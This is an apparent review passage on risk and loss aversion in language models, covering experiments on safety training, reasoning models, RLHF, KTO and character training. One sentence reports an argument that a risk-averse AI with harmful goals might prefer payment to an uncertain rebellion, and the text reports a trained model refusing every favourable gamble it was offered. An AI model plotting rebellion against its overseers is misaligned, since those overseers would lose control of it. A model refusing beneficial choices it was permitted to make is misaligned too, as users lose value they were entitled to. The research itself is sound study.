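Safety training teaches a model to avoid harm, and that caution might spread to decisions about money. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, tested this on a version of Mistral 7B, a model from 2023. They trained separate versions to be harmless, helpful or honest, and another to be all three, using about 180 questions that each had a good and a bad answer. They then asked each version 180 times whether, as an investor, it was risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse. The version trained for all three qualities answered "risk-averse" about 98% of the time.

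That figure comes from the model's descriptions of itself. A separate task measured its choices. The model had $10 and could stake any part of it on an even chance of doubling or losing the stake. The average stake was $6.98 before the training, $5.00 after training for harmlessness alone and $1.82 after training for all three qualities. Every stake has the same expected value, so the model lost no money on average by staking less.

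The revised version of the paper, *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025), used a bet with a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the stake and a 67% chance of losing it, for an average gain of 15.5 cents per dollar staked. Mistral's average stake still fell after training, from $5.65 to $1.05. The researchers also trained GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.1 8B and a small Qwen2.5 model. Across the five models, a 10% rise in the score on ethical questions led to a 2% to 8% fall in risk-taking, depending on the task.

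This is evidence of risk aversion but not necessarily of loss aversion, since risk aversion can occur even when every outcome is a gain. The bet above can't distinguish the two. A chooser with a straight value curve, undistorted probabilities and a λ above 0.825/0.67 (about 1.23) would stake nothing, but so might one with a λ of 1 and a strong dislike of uncertainty.

Another of their tasks, in which the model chose between a sure 28 and five coin flips, offers a better clue. The flips ranged from 24 or 36 up to 2 or 70. After the training, Mistral's average choice fell from about the fourth option to the second, the flip for 24 or 36. None of these outcomes is a loss if the reference point is zero. If the model instead used the sure 28 as its reference point, this flip would risk a loss of 4 for a gain of 8, and the next three would risk 8 for 16, 12 for 24 and 16 for 32. Under the standard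 value function, these four flips are the same bet at different sizes, so the model would favour the largest of the four or none of them. Consistently choosing the smallest looks more like ordinary caution.

Ouyang and colleagues also argue that the caution is hard to reverse, because the fully trained Mistral staked nothing even when they told it to be risk-loving. But it also staked nothing when they told it to be neutral or risk-averse, so it may have stopped responding to such instructions. Its allocations between shares and bonds also varied little, at 3.9 out of 10 under risk-loving instructions, 3.4 under neutral ones and 3.6 under risk-averse ones. The version they trained only for harmlessness could still take risks, and staked $9.00 when told to be risk-loving, more than the original model's $8.16.

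Training on so few examples can change a small model in unintended ways. Mistral's accuracy at judging the sentiment of a text fell from 70% to 17%, though the other four models changed little. The self-descriptions also differed between experiments. Training for harmlessness alone made the answers risk-neutral in the 2024 experiment but all risk-averse in the revision, which used a different starting version of Mistral and a reworded question.

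These results are now mainly of historical interest. Ouyang and colleagues only trained models to imitate good answers, while developers train current models on far more varied data and with other methods. Extensive safety training evidently does not have to make models timid about gambling, since GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash took nearly all the favourable gambles that Marks and Vollberg offered.

### Reasoning and conversational models

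Training to solve problems step by step seems to have a larger effect. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models and 360 people in the United States on three pairs of gambles. Each pair also had a version in which the same amounts were losses.

| Option A | Option B | Expected values |
|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33.00 and 32.64 |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 and 3,500 |
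| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 and 0.80 |

Ge and colleagues showed the options in both orders and varied whether the model had to explain its choice. They compared each model's choices with those of a hypothetical chooser who always takes the option with the higher expected value. The correlation was between 0.86 and 1 for the reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was below 0.5 for GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, which Ge and colleagues class as conversational, and 0.14 for people. None of the seven models closely matched people, as the highest correlation between any model's choices and the human answers was 0.42.

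Ge and colleagues also report that framing hardly affected the reasoning models but affected the conversational ones more than it affected people. "Framing" has an unusual meaning here. In the money problem, the gain and loss versions lead to the same final amounts. In this experiment they do not: one version offers a chance to win 5,000 and the other a chance to lose it. The measure of consistency for each pair is

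1 − |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|

where p is the share of answers that choose option A. A chooser gets the full score by reversing the choice when gains become losses. The next table applies the formula to the pair with the certain 3,500.

| Chooser | Gambles for gains | Gambles for losses | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows expected value | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Cautious with gains, gambles with losses | 0% | 100% | 1 |
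| Always takes the certain amount | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The measure therefore gives the typical human pattern from prospect theory a perfect consistency score and gives steady caution a zero. This may be why people scored so well. A model that always picks the first option would also score zero, and option order strongly affected the conversational models. The reasoning models' close match with expected value is better evidence about them, and it rules out the human pattern.

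That match does not show that reasoning models ignore wording in general, because they still reacted to the wording of Payne's stories, where the options were equally good. In the gambles used by Ge and colleagues, one option is always better, and a model can find it by calculation. None of these gambles mixes gains with losses, so they cannot be used to measure λ either.

Ge and colleagues compared conversational and reasoning versions of three open models, Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3 30B and Olmo 3 7B. In each case, the version trained in mathematical reasoning followed expected value more closely, which suggests that the difference may come from that training.

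A result from Wang, Li and Chen seems to contradict this. Their best utility function predicted only 60% of the choices made by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model, compared with a higher share for base Llama. This is perhaps because some of the paired lotteries had equal expected values, so a model that follows expected value could choose either one. But ties would have to make up about 80% of the pairs to explain the whole result. The model learned by imitating solutions from the much larger DeepSeek-R1, and it may be less reliable.

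### What the Olmo 3 checkpoints show

The developers of Olmo 3 published a copy of the model after each stage of post-training: first training on example answers, then direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning. Ge and colleagues fitted a consistency parameter, β, to each copy's choices. A higher β means more reliable choices, and the fit capped β at 1,000. The table gives β for gains and then for losses in the 7-billion-parameter models.

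| Copy saved after | Instruct, stated odds | Think, stated odds | Think, past payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers | 309 / 130 | 1,000 / 509 | 22 / 11 |
| Pairs of answers (DPO) | 320 / 142 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 824 |
| Reinforcement learning | 215 / 121 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 466 |

When the odds are stated, the conversational model (Instruct) and the reasoning model (Think) already differ after the first stage, which trains them on example answers, and later stages change little. Ge and colleagues therefore suggest that the example answers are the main source of the difference. If so, the mathematical training they credit elsewhere in the paper would work mostly by having the model imitate worked solutions, and less through later rewards.

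The exception is the last column, where the prompts listed 20 or 100 past payoffs instead of probabilities and the model's choices became much more consistent during DPO. The 32-billion-parameter Think model already had a β of 418 for gains and 355 for losses before DPO, so the large jump may be particular to the smaller model.

The developers built the Instruct model from the Think model rather than from the base model. They used the Think model as it stood after training on example answers, when it already followed expected value almost perfectly if the odds were stated. Training on conversational examples then made its choices less consistent, so later training can remove this behaviour as well as add it.

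The Instruct model may have lost a habit of working through the problem rather than an attitude to money. The Think model writes out its reasoning before it answers, so it has a chance to calculate both expected values. Asking a conversational model for a mathematical explanation did not reliably help, but the prompt asked for "your choice" plus an explanation, so the model could choose first and justify it afterwards. A fairer comparison would make both models calculate before choosing. The experiment also left out the base model, so it can't show how the model behaved before the first stage of training.

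### Whether human feedback makes preferences more human

Bini and colleagues, who found that newer models gave more human-like answers about preferences, conjectured that learning from human feedback was the cause. The mechanism is plausible. In the usual method, raters compare two answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer:

P(rater prefers answer 1) = logistic(reward of answer 1 − reward of answer 2)

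A language model can learn systematic errors from the people who rate its answers. If raters prefer the sure option when a question mentions gains and the gamble when it mentions losses, the reward model will learn to reward that pattern, and the language model then learns to give answers with a high predicted reward. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) adds that standard methods treat all feedback as equally reliable, although people judge less rationally in some conditions, such as time pressure.

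Raters could pass errors such as loss aversion on to a model only if they made those errors when comparing answers. Most requests to a chatbot do not involve gambles, and when one does, a rater may prefer the answer with the correct calculation. Raters who like careful, qualified advice could also make a model more risk averse without making it loss averse.

Olmo 3 provides the closest test of the conjecture, and the results don't support it. DPO hardly changed the Instruct model's choices. It made the Think model's choices from past payoffs more consistent, which moved them further from those of people, whose β was about 7 for both gains and losses. The test is only partial, because preference data can come from other models as well as human raters. The base model's stronger ratings for gains also suggest that some human-like or unusual patterns exist before any feedback.

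The findings of Bini and colleagues and of Ge and colleagues are still compatible. Bini and colleagues tested models from 2022 to 2024, and each new generation changed the training text, model size and every stage of post-training together, so their comparison cannot isolate the effect of feedback. Most of the reasoning models in Ge and colleagues' experiment date from 2025, and all of them faced a different kind of problem. The options in the money problem have equal expected value, so a model can give the human-like pair of answers without giving up expected value, whereas in Ge and colleagues' gambles that pattern means taking the worse option.

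The two studies agree on one point, since Ge and colleagues found that among the open models, larger ones tended to be closer both to people and to expected value. A model can become more rational on questions that calculation settles and more human-like on the rest.

A clean test of the conjecture would be to train two copies of the same instruction-tuned model, one on human ratings and the other on ratings from a program that ignores how a problem describes its outcomes. If human feedback is the cause, only the first copy should become more sensitive to gains and losses.

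### A training objective from prospect theory

One method of learning from feedback uses prospect theory explicitly. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which needs only a label of good or bad for each answer, where DPO needs pairs. The method compares the model in training with a fixed copy from before this stage, called the reference model. For each answer, it calculates

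r = log(probability under the new model / probability under the reference model)

If the new model is twice as likely to give the answer, r is log 2, or about 0.69. The method then values the answer relative to a reference point, z₀:

value of a good answer = λ_D × logistic(β(r − z₀))

value of a bad answer = λ_U × logistic(β(z₀ − r))

The loss for each answer is λ_D minus its value if the answer is good, or λ_U minus its value if it is bad, and the training loss is the average over all answers. Training reduces this loss by making good answers more likely and bad answers less likely. Here β controls how quickly the value levels off as r moves away from z₀, which differs from its role in the Olmo table. Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the 1992 power curve with the logistic function because the exponent made training unstable.

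The reference point, z₀, measures how far the new model has drifted from the reference model overall. In theory it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of r over the new model's own answers. This is slow to compute, so in practice the method matches each prompt in a small batch with the answer to a different prompt, averages r over these mismatched pairs and replaces a negative result with zero. Suppose a good answer has become twice as likely, so that r is 0.69. This counts as a gain if z₀ is 0.2 but as a loss if z₀ is 0.9, because the model has then changed even more on unrelated answers. The method therefore gives little reward for raising the probability of everything at once.

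The weights λ_D, for good answers, and λ_U, for bad ones, replace the single λ of prospect theory. Both are 1 by default, which means no loss aversion. When the data contain equal numbers of good and bad answers, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a λ_D between 1 and 1.5 times λ_U, so that good answers count at least as much as bad ones. When there are ten bad answers for every good one, they recommend 10 to 15 times λ_U to make up for the imbalance. They suggest that more weight on bad answers may suit tasks such as preventing toxic language.

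A gain in this method is a rise in the log-probability of an answer, and dollars appear only as words in the prompt. Suppose a prompt offers the coin flip that wins $6 or loses $5, and a rater labels "accept" good and "decline" bad. Suppose also that λ_D is 1 and λ_U is 2.25, the classic human value. At the start, when r and z₀ are both zero, the training pushes "decline" down 2.25 times as hard as it pushes "accept" up. This loss-averse setting therefore makes the model more willing to risk $5, or less willing if the rater swaps the labels.

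This method uses prospect theory to describe how strongly a person is assumed to react to the quality of an answer, not how the trained model should value a bet. What the model learns about money therefore depends on the labels. Loss-averse raters could pass on their attitude through this method, as they could through DPO or any other method that learns from their judgements.

The reported benefits also concern answer quality. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that their method matched or beat DPO in models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. When they replaced the value curve with a straight line, which they call "risk-neutral", the score on a set of hard reasoning tasks fell from 52.6% to 6.1%. This drop shows that the curve helps training, but it is not evidence about whether the model would be risk-neutral when offered a gamble.

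Ethayarajh and colleagues also prove that DPO and PPO-Clip, a common algorithm for reinforcement learning from human feedback, belong to the same mathematical family as their own method. If such an objective were enough to make a model loss averse about money, loss aversion should be common among models that learned from feedback. But the newer models that follow expected value closely have a λ only slightly above 1. Researchers could test the objective itself by training two copies of a model on the same labels, one with λ_U at 1 and the other at 2.25, and then offering both the same mixed gambles.

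## Inducing or removing the patterns on purpose

Developers and users can try to change how a model treats money by telling it how to decide, presenting the options differently, giving it a character to play, or training it further. The effects of the first three last only while the text stays in the prompt, whereas training changes the model itself. In experiments so far, a general instruction to be rational has had a small effect, and a detailed description of how to value money has had a much larger one. Changes made through training did not always carry over to new tasks.

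### Telling a model to be rational

Bini and colleagues began their prompts with a sentence asking the model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility. Across their twelve models from 2022 to 2024, this raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points on questions about preferences and 3.3 points on questions about beliefs. Asking the models to be ordinary retail investors lowered the share by 3.9 points on preference questions and had no clear effect on belief questions.

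The researchers then added more help on three questions from prospect theory, including a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility from final wealth. This procedure is enough to solve the money problem. With a square-root utility function and no other wealth, a sure $1,500 has a utility of 38.7 and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000 has an expected utility of 38.2, so the sure amount is better in both versions. Yet the share of rational answers was about 10 percentage points lower than with the one-sentence instruction alone, though the drop was not statistically significant.

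The answer format may be the cause. The standard prompt required the choice first, then a confidence score, and then an explanation of fewer than 50 words. If the longer prompts kept this format, the models had to choose before writing out the calculation.

The answer format also weakens Bini and colleagues' explanation of how the one-sentence instruction works. The models labelled their reasoning as intuitive or analytical, and the instruction made the analytical label 11 points more common. Answers with that label were about 40 points more likely to be rational, so Bini and colleagues conclude that the instruction works partly by changing how the models reason. But the label came last in the answer, so a model could have added it to justify a choice it had already made.

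The other addition was a summary of prospect theory, with a warning to avoid the mistakes it describes. Compared with the one-sentence instruction, it lowered the share of rational answers by 29 points and raised the share of human-like answers by 20 points. Bini and colleagues suggest that the extra information may have overloaded the models. The models may also have copied the behaviour in the summary, as GPT-4o did when Yechiam and Tarabeih gave it research on loss aversion, although GPT-4o was told to rely only on that research and these models were warned against the behaviour. Testing an equally long text on another subject would help separate copying from overload. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only three questions.

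Ross and colleagues had similar trouble with GPT-4 in 2024. Telling it to seek or avoid risks and losses barely changed its value curve for gains, and its curve for losses bent in an unexpected direction. Asking it to think step by step made little difference. One worked example shifted its choices as intended, but when the prompt contained one gain example and one loss example, GPT-4 confused them.

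GPT-4 also advised older people to be less loss averse than younger ones, but when it played a teenager or a senior citizen, it became less loss averse in both roles. These shifts in λ may mean little, because Hartley and colleagues (2025), in *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour*, suspect that the estimates came from gambles that never mixed gains with losses, and such gambles cannot measure λ.

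### Showing the amounts together

When GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5 rated how gains and losses would feel, their curves became almost straight once they saw all the amounts together. One possible reason is that a rating scale has no fixed unit. Suppose a model rates each gain against the largest gain it has in mind:

rating = 50 × amount / largest amount in mind

A model shown £2 alone might compare it with gains up to £3 and give a rating of 33. Shown £10 alone, the model might compare it with gains up to £13 and give a rating of 38, which is hardly higher even though the amount is five times as large. In a list that runs up to £12, the largest amount is the same for every entry, so £2 gets a rating of 8 and £10 gets 42. Nobody has tested this explanation, and copying may also play a part.

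Straighter ratings do not guarantee more neutral choices, since Kimi K2.5's λ rose when it saw all its gambles together. Models also do not always notice that two problems in the same request are equivalent. Three of the large models that Bini and colleagues tested gave different answers to the two versions of the money problem when shown both at once. However, the prompt told them to treat the scenarios as completely separate, which discouraged a comparison that could have helped. Asking for the final amounts before the choice would be a better test.

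### Assigned personalities

Hartley and colleagues gave GPT-4o personalities based on the five traits that psychologists most often measure. A prompt for low conscientiousness, for example, described the model as very messy, very lazy and very careless. For each gamble, the model gave its reason and then named the sure amount it would accept instead. Without an assigned personality, GPT-4o was close to risk neutral, and its λ was statistically indistinguishable from 1.

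Openness to experience had the clearest effect on the value curve. As it rose, the exponents for gains and losses rose (correlations of 0.63 and 0.44) and λ fell (−0.55). Hartley and colleagues interpret this as more risk-taking with gains and less with losses, as in people. But no personality made GPT-4o risk-seeking with gains or risk-averse with losses, so greater openness mostly brought its choices closer to expected value. Psychologists often count intelligence and analytical thinking as part of openness, so a prompt for low openness may have amounted to an instruction to play someone who calculates badly.

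Agreeableness correlated more strongly with λ (−0.68) than openness did. The results also varied between models. In the older GPT-4-Turbo, greater openness lowered both exponents overall. The expected pattern appeared only among prompts that used the same adjectives at different strengths, and did not hold when the prompts switched to the opposite adjectives.

Liu, Tang and colleagues found in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* that models matched their risk-taking to a persona reasonably well in simple situations but less well in complex ones. The investor profiles in *Calibrating Behavioral Parameters* had a similar limit, as they raised λ but didn't produce a disposition effect.

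### Three thousand simulated drivers

Han, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing human biases in route choice using large language models*, used GPT-5 to simulate 3,000 travellers choosing between a steady route and a more variable one with the same average travel time. The travellers were divided equally among ten profiles, including a cautious retired worker going to hospital and a vlogger who enjoys uncertainty. The prompts described these attitudes in words and contained no prospect-theory parameters. Han and colleagues fitted the parameters afterwards and found exponents of 0.40 for gains and 0.64 for losses, with a loss-aversion coefficient (λ) of 1.43.

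About 66% of the travellers took the steady route in the five gain cases, where everyone would arrive early or on time. Only 41% took it in the five loss cases, where everyone would arrive on time or late. Han and colleagues conclude that language models can reproduce human biases. The chance of arriving on time is a simpler explanation for the switch.

| Loss case | On time, steady route | On time, variable route | Travellers choosing the variable route |
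|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 70% | 80% | 52% |
| 7 | 50% | 70% | 52% |
| 8 | 30% | 55% | 53% |
| 9 | 15% | 45% | 64% |
| 10 | 0% | 30% | 75% |

In case 10, anyone who takes the steady route is certain to be late, so even a cautious person with a hospital appointment has a good reason to avoid it.

The λ of 1.43 does not show loss aversion either, because no case combined gains with losses and the choice formula had no consistency parameter. The fitted exponents also depend on the mix of traveller profiles, which was 50% cautious, 30% neutral and 20% risk-seeking. With equal numbers of each, the steady route's share in the gain cases would have been about 53%, and the exponent for gains would also have changed. A simulation can therefore match an overall human percentage because its designer chose the right mix of profiles.

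### A fixed degree of risk aversion

Describing a character as cautious leaves open how cautious it should be. A utility function can specify this exactly. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, used

u(x) = −exp(−0.01x)

where x is a change in the agent's money, in dollars. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion. To find what a coin flip for $100 or nothing is worth, first take its average utility:

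½ × (−e^−1) + ½ × (−1) = −0.684

Then find the sure amount c with the same utility:

−exp(−0.01c) = −0.684, so c = −100 × ln(0.684), or about $38

The agent prefers a sure $39 to the coin flip, but prefers the flip to a sure $37. Its utility can never rise above zero, so making a large prize even larger adds almost no utility. A 50% chance of a billion dollars is worth only about $69 to it.

The agent's current wealth, W, makes no difference, because

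−exp(−0.01(W + x)) = exp(−0.01W) × u(x)

The factor exp(−0.01W) is positive and the same for every option, so it cannot change their ranking. This agent values the flip at $38 whether it has $100 or $50,000 in the bank, while someone with logarithmic utility would value it at about $41 with the smaller balance and almost $50 with the larger. Uncertain income from elsewhere also cancels out if it is independent of the gamble. Developers can therefore judge whether a choice fits the target without knowing what else the agent has.

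Prospect theory and constant absolute risk aversion both leave out total wealth, but prospect theory's curve changes shape at the reference point. Constant absolute risk aversion uses a single smooth curve and ranks final amounts consistently, so an agent with these preferences takes the sure $1,500 in both versions of the money problem.

In the second version of a 1992 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman added $70 to every fixed amount. This agent would ask for a prize of $172 in the first version and $242 in the second, an increase of $70. The students' median answer rose by only $37.

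The agent can still look loss averse in a test with only one size of bet. It needs a prize of about $105 to risk $50 on a coin flip, which suggests a λ of about 2. But it needs only $5.26 to risk $5, and no prize is large enough to make it risk $70. Under prospect theory with equal exponents for gains and losses, the ratio of prize to loss would be the same at every bet size.

### Training on small bets or on a character

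Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) argues that a risk-averse agent would be useful because, if it turned out to have harmful goals, it might prefer a modest payment to an uncertain rebellion. Training is affordable only with small bets, so this works only if the caution carries over to enormous ones.

In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) compared training on worked answers, DPO on pairs of answers, and activation steering as ways to change risk aversion in Qwen3-8B. The effect of training on worked answers carried over only partially to much larger stakes.

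Dhoot and colleagues instead trained a model using a written description of a character. They gave one copy of the model the description, which included the utility function and statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". A second copy answered 960 open-ended questions about decisions without seeing the description, and they trained it to answer more like the first copy would. None of the questions used the benchmark's format, a menu of gambles with numerical odds.

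The next table shows how often each model chose the gamble with the highest value under the target utility function, averaged over medium, high and astronomical stakes. Dhoot and colleagues wrote twelve versions of the description, and the table uses the best one for each model. The last column gives the result for the best of three training methods from Zhang and colleagues, all of which used small gambles in the benchmark's format.

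| Model | Before training | Description in the prompt | Trained on the description | Trained on small gambles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 44% | 85% | 54% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 19% | 86% | 39% | 43% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 10% | 87% | 86% | 66% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14% | 88% | 91% | 89% |

The 69% for Qwen3.5 9B excludes many answers that the researchers could not read. Choosing the best of twelve descriptions also makes character training look somewhat more effective than it is.

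All four models did well with the description in the prompt. The description had a far larger effect than the one sentence Bini and colleagues used, although the tasks and models differ. Training reproduced the effect in the Gemma models but not in the Qwen models. After training on its best description, Qwen3.8 27B endorsed 97% of statements expressing risk aversion but chose the right gamble only 39% of the time.

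Statements about identity, such as "I am risk-averse", worked better than rules about what to do in each situation. Gemma 4 31B made the right choice 83% of the time when trained on identity statements and 56% when trained on rules, both without worked examples or a table of utilities. Adding worked examples usually made the results worse. The amount of training mattered more than most details of the text, and the Gemma models changed little until they had trained on several million tokens (pieces of words).

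### When caution goes too far

Gemma 4 31B improved as the stakes rose, from 86% at medium stakes to 97% at astronomical ones. This improvement may be less impressive than it looks. In one benchmark item, the first option has an 86% chance of winning $28,000 and a 14% chance of losing $70,000. The second has a 78% chance of winning $890,000 and a 22% chance of losing $70,000. At this scale, the target utility function depends almost entirely on the chance of the loss, so a model can choose correctly without any calculation by picking the option less likely to lose.

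Dhoot and colleagues also changed the format of the decisions. The first four columns below give the share of answers that matched the target. In the last column, the right answer was to accept a favourable gamble.

| Trained model | Choice inside a larger task | Tool call | Odds in words | Dividing a budget | Favourable gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 86% | 97% | 100% | 75% | 97% |
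| Qwen3.8 27B | 97% | 100% | 97% | 86% | 98% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 67% | 90% | 95% | 56% | 59% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The Qwen models, which appeared to have learned least on the main benchmark, did best on these tests. The main benchmark included an instruction to think briefly and return only a label, while these tests did not. When dividing a budget, the trained Qwen models typically wrote thousands of tokens. They may have learned how to calculate the answer but needed to write at length to do it.

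After training, Gemma 4 31B typically answered the budget questions in two tokens and put nothing into the gamble. It also refused all 64 favourable gambles, although it had accepted all of them before training and when the description was in its prompt. Training made the model cautious but left out the calculation that was supposed to limit that caution.

Caution about one resource did not always extend to others. Gemma 4 31B matched the target in 81% of choices about computing time, up from 23%, but stayed at 15% for choices about saving lives and rose only from 21% to 26% for a user's money. The benchmark counts these low scores as failures. However, the description called for the model to apply its caution to its own resources and follow a user's preferences with theirs, so some of the apparent failures could be the model following instructions.

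None of the evaluations kept a gamble fixed while changing only the bank balance or the gain and loss wording, so it is unclear whether the training made choices independent of wealth or removed framing effects, as the utility function requires.

The most consistent side effect was a stronger preference for immediate rewards, even though the utility function does not include time. The table compares the average for the twelve descriptions with the result for a control character who looks after a small mineral museum.

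| Model | Before training | Risk-averse character | Museum character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 55% | 68% | 63% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 33% | 72% | 53% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 25% | 43% | 28% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7% | 26% | 6% |

In the Qwen models, about half of the increase also appeared with the museum character, so this kind of training may cause much of it regardless of the character. In the Gemma models, nearly all of the increase was specific to the risk-averse character. Phrases in that character's description about modest, reliable pay and being content with enough might have encouraged the models to take a smaller reward now, but Dhoot and colleagues did not test which phrases were responsible. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

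## Whether an aligned agent should reproduce or correct them

Suppose an agent manages money for someone who hates small losses and keeps a separate account for holidays. The agent could decide as that person would, or it could ignore the account labels and consider only the totals. Making models more capable will not necessarily resolve this choice, since the more advanced models that Bini and colleagues tested gave more human-like answers about preferences. Developers have to choose which behaviour to aim for, and the right choice depends on whose money it is and what the owner has asked the agent to do.

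### The argument for correction

The argument has three premises:

1. The quality of a choice depends on its possible outcomes and their probabilities, however someone describes them.
2. Reference dependence makes choices change when only the description changes.
3. An agent should choose what is best for the person it serves.

Together they imply that what an agent does for that person should not depend on a reference point. If a model recommends an investment with a 60% chance of success but hesitates when the user mentions a 40% chance of failure, at least one of the two answers is not the best it could give.

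*Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* (Rabin, 2000) showed that refusing small bets cannot be defended as prudence on the grounds that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. Suppose someone maximises expected utility and, at every level of wealth, refuses a coin flip that wins $11 or loses $10. For this person, the next $11 can add no more utility than the last $10 did, so each of the next 11 dollars is worth, on average, at most 10/11 as much as each of the last 10. Since marginal utility never rises with wealth, the dollar at the top of this $21 range is worth at most 10/11 as much as the dollar at the bottom.

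The person would refuse the same flip when $21 richer, which multiplies the value of a dollar by 10/11 again. After 50 such steps, or about $1,050, a dollar is worth less than 1% as much as it was at the start. Because the value keeps shrinking at this rate, even an unlimited prize is worth no more to the person than $231 (21 × 11) would be if every dollar kept its starting value. Rabin's full theorem gives tighter limits. The table shows some of them, and all the bets in it are coin flips.

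| Someone who always refuses to | must also refuse to |
|---|---|
| risk $10 to win $11 | risk $100 to win any amount |
| risk $100 to win $105 | risk $2,000 to win any amount |
| risk $100 to win $110 | risk $1,000 to win any amount |
| risk $1,000 to win $1,250 | risk $6,000 to win any amount |

Many people would refuse the bets on the left, but hardly anyone would refuse to risk $1,000 for an even chance of a billion. The result holds even if someone refuses small bets only below a certain level of wealth. Someone who refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $105 whenever they have less than $350,000 must, with $340,000, also refuse an even chance of losing $4,000 or gaining $635,670. Something other than the declining value of money must therefore explain why people refuse the small bets. Rabin suggests loss aversion and the habit of judging each bet in isolation.

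Rabin's theorem rules out the most respectable justification for the refusals, which was the explanation economists gave, but it does not prove that the refusals are mistakes. Someone who believes that losses matter in themselves could conclude that expected utility over total wealth is the wrong standard.

An older example shows the cost more clearly. In 1963 the economist Paul Samuelson described a colleague who refused a coin flip that would win $200 or lose $100, but was willing to take 100 of them. The 100 flips win $5,000 on average. Rabin notes that they have only a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing any money overall, and a 1 in 62,000 chance of losing more than $1,000.

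Samuelson proved that the colleague's two answers are inconsistent with expected utility if the colleague would refuse a single flip at every level of wealth he might reach during the 100 flips. Whatever happened in the first 99 flips, he would rather stop than take the last one, so 100 flips are worse for him than 99. The same reasoning makes 99 worse than 98, and so on down to none.

Prospect theory allows both answers. With the 1992 parameter values and equal weights, one flip has a value of about −11.8, so a loss-averse person refuses it. Two flips judged together have a value of about +17.9, because the chance of ending with a loss falls from a half to a quarter. The decision depends on how many flips the person puts in one mental account. Someone who refuses one flip a day for 100 days gives up $5,000 on average, although they would have accepted the same flips as a package. (With a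 λ below about 1.84, which includes the lower modern estimates, they would accept even the single flip.)

An agent that makes many small decisions for one person can consider them together more easily than the person can. Samuelson's bet is therefore the best practical argument for correction, because the agent only has to take all the bets into account.

### Objections to the premises

People feel losses as well as having less money, and if those feelings are part of the outcome, one option can be better than another that leaves them with the same amount. Someone who would lie awake over a $100 loss has a reason to avoid it besides the money.

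The argument for correction can include such feelings, but only those the choice would cause. If an agent took 100 of Samuelson's flips over a year and reported each one, its client would see roughly 50 losses, but if it reported only the yearly total, the client would almost certainly see a gain. Concern for feelings may therefore be a reason to report less often, with the client's agreement, rather than change the bets.

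The agent also needs to predict people's feelings accurately, and its own ratings are a poor way to do so. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg found that most models' ratings favoured gains, so they warn against using them to forecast how people will feel.

Reference dependence does not always make choices depend on wording. A retired person who would have to sell their home if their savings fell below $200,000 has good reason to give extra weight to losses below that threshold. The threshold stays the same however an adviser words the options, and a utility function over final wealth can include a bend at that point. An agent can respect this kind of loss aversion without inconsistency. The argument for correction applies to reference points that change even though the facts have stayed the same.

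Mental accounts have a different defence, as a means of self-control. Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin, in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (1981), modelled a person as a farsighted planner and a series of doers who care only about the present. The planner cannot order the doers to save, but can set rules that limit them, such as never touching the holiday money. An agent that treated all of a person's money as interchangeable could break a rule that the person had set on purpose.

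This shows that a separate account can lead to better outcomes, which count under an outcome-based standard. Breaking fungibility is therefore not by itself evidence of harm. An agent has to find out whether a particular account restrains spending and whether that protection is worth its drawbacks.

The hardest premise to defend is that an agent should choose what is best for the person. An agent that sells someone's shares against their wishes has wronged them even if the price falls the next day. The agent should therefore choose what is best only within the authority the person has given it.

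That limit still leaves room for correction, because people can authorize an agent to make a whole class of decisions. Samuelson's colleague, if shown 100 flips as a package, might tell an agent to accept every bet of that kind up to $100. The agent could then follow his wishes by taking a flip that he would have refused on the day. If he later said no to a particular flip, the agent could remind him of his earlier instruction but should not take the bet.

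### How welfare economists treat inconsistent choices

Economists usually infer what is good for people from what they choose, but this is difficult when the choice changes with the wording. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a cautious rule under which one option counts as better than another only if the person never picks the other when both are available, whatever the wording, order or default.

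Under this rule, neither option is better for someone who takes the sure $1,500 when the choice is worded as a gain and the coin flip when it is worded as a loss. The rule still ranks options that people choose between consistently, such as $1,600 over $1,500. Bernheim and Rangel also let an observer disregard choices based on a demonstrable misunderstanding, such as those of a borrower who has misread the interest rate. An agent could follow the rule by correcting factual errors and leaving the remaining conflicts to the user, but it would often have no recommendation in just the cases where people ask for one.

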